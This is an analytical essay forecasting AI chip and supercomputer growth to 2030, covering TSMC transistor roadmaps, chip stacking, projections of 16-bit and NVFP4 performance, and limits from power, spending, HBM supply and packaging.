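In March 2024 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, and its chief scientist, Philip Wong, forecast a GPU with more than a trillion transistors within a decade. PC Gamer's *TSMC makes the world's graphics chips and predicts within a decade* reports that they expected it to combine several dies, side by side or stacked. The forecast is cautious, since growing from Blackwell's 208 billion transistors in 2024 to a trillion by 2034 requires a doubling only every 4.4 years.

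TSMC has also set a more ambitious goal of a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Plans to Put a Trillion Transistors on a Single Package*. Reaching it from Rubin's 336 billion would require the count to double every 2.5 years. The same plan aims for 200 billion transistors on a single die, compared with up to 168 billion on each of Rubin's. A package of two such dies would have 400 billion transistors, 19% more than Rubin, so a trillion would require five dies.

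Nvidia's cancelled four-die Rubin package shows how hard that may be. Even with four dies, it would have had only about 670 billion transistors at the same count per die.

In the longer term, Brunion and colleagues expect shrinking to end with the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks an NMOS and a PMOS transistor. They see no proposed device that could continue the trend after that. Transistors made from carbon nanotubes or sheets a few atoms thick might, but nobody has yet shown that they can keep improving speed, power and area together.

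CMOS 2.0, a proposal for stacking specialised layers, builds on methods that manufacturers already use. AMD bonds extra memory to some of its processors, tripling the size of their largest cache. Engineers have bonded layers with connections 400 nanometres apart, close enough to divide a single circuit between layers.

Stacking whole wafers introduces a new kind of waste, because every layer must have the same area. A two-layer design that fills one layer and only 60% of the other uses 80% of its silicon. The chip's transistor count would also be harder to interpret than those of today's chips, since designers would optimise some layers for storage or for carrying signals rather than for arithmetic.

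### Two projections to 2030

The next table extends each trend for four years from 2026. The ranges in brackets come from the studies' 90% confidence intervals and assume the trends continue.

| Trend | Growth per year | Growth from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package, doubling every 2 years | 1.41 × | 4.0 × |
| Transistors per package, doubling every 3 years | 1.26 × | 2.5 × |
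| 16-bit peak per chip, all makers | 1.38 × (1.28–1.48) | 3.6 × (2.7–4.8) |
| 16-bit peak per chip, leading supercomputers | 1.6 × (1.5–1.7) | 6.6 × (5.1–8.4) |
| Fastest dense peak of Nvidia's largest GPU | 1.87 × | 12 × |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 × (1.36–1.66) | 4.9 × (3.4–7.6) |
| 16-bit peak of leading supercomputers | 2.5 × (2.4–2.7) | 39 × (33–53) |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2.5 × | 39 × |

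The two methods give similar forecasts for one chip's performance in 16-bit arithmetic if transistor counts double every two years. A successor to Rubin would then have 1.3 trillion transistors and, at the same performance per transistor, reach 16 petaFLOP/s. The direct trend across all makers gives 15 petaFLOP/s, with a range of 11 to 19. If transistor counts double only every three years, as the count per die has at Nvidia since Volta, the transistor-based forecast falls to 10 petaFLOP/s.

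In NVFP4, the fastest number format, the two methods' forecasts differ by a factor of three. Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s would rise to 140 if performance grew only as fast as transistor counts, and to about 430 if it kept growing at Nvidia's rate since 2017.

For whole systems, the two forecasts differ tenfold. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power. If computing power grows from there at the rate of transistor counts, doubling every two years, a system would have 6 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The direct trend gives 59 million, with a range of 50 to 80 million.

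Most of that gap closes once the transistor forecast includes the number of chips. If the number of chips in leading systems keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, and transistors per chip quadruple, the systems' computing power rises 26-fold, to about 39 million H100-equivalents. The result is 19 million with the lower estimate for chip numbers and transistors per chip doubling every three years, and 63 million with the higher estimate and a two-year doubling. If FLOP/s per transistor also doubled, as it did for Nvidia in FP8 between Hopper and Rubin, the top of the range would rise to about 130 million.

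Colossus 2 may also be a poor starting point, because it was well above the earlier trend. The extrapolation by Pilz and colleagues, which starts from the first Colossus, reaches only 20 million H100-equivalents in June 2030. Changing the starting point therefore changes the direct forecast by a factor of about three, a larger difference than its confidence interval covers.

### What could break the trends

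The trend in Nvidia's fastest format comes partly from shortening numbers from 16 bits to 4. TPP removes most of that effect, and by that measure Nvidia's largest GPU improved 70-fold from Volta to Rubin instead of 280-fold. At that rate, 1.6-fold a year, the gain by 2030 would be 6.6-fold instead of 12-fold. If AI models can't use numbers shorter than 4 bits, the lower estimate is the better guide for a single chip. Even that gain depends on Nvidia continuing to find other ways to get more from each transistor.

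Pilz and colleagues consider power the limit most likely to stop the growth of individual supercomputers. Peak performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, far more slowly than total performance. If Colossus 2 uses about a gigawatt, a system 39 times as fast would need about 12 gigawatts in 2030, even if efficiency kept improving at that rate for four more years. Pilz and colleagues estimate 9 gigawatts, which is as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. Developers could divide a training run among several sites to reduce the power needed at each, but the industry as a whole would still need as much.

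Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts all the AI chips sold by early 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These would draw over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 20 with servers and cooling. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improved at the same rate as before, AI chips would need about 240 gigawatts by early 2030.

Spending also limits growth in computing power. If computing power and prices kept changing at their current rates, annual spending on AI chips would approach $2 trillion by the end of 2029. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of an AI forecasting model, assumes that growth in computing power will slow because leading companies would otherwise each need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on their next data centres around 2030. Sales growth may already be slowing, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence isn't statistically significant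 and that any slowdown may reflect a pause while buyers waited for Rubin.

Memory supply could limit the number of chips, their usable speed or both. Each Rubin needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, 3.6 times as much as an H100. If memory per chip grows another 3.6-fold by 2030, and the number of chips in a leading system grows 6.6-fold, such a system will need 24 times as much HBM. A shortage would leave makers with logic dies they couldn't sell as AI chips, or make them ship chips with less memory. A forecast based on transistor counts would not account for this because the counts exclude HBM.

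Packaging problems would affect the transistor forecast most directly. If packages stay at two dies and TSMC reaches its goal of 200 billion transistors per die in 2030, the count per package will rise only 1.2-fold in four years instead of fourfold. Buyers could make up for some of the shortfall by installing more packages, if they had enough power and fast enough links between them.

The price per transistor matters too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Trends in GPU price-performance* noted that some analysts expected transistors to cost more on TSMC's 3 nm node than on its 5 nm node. If the price per transistor stayed flat, a GPU with four times as many transistors would cost four times as much, and performance per dollar could grow only through better designs, shorter number formats or lower profit margins.
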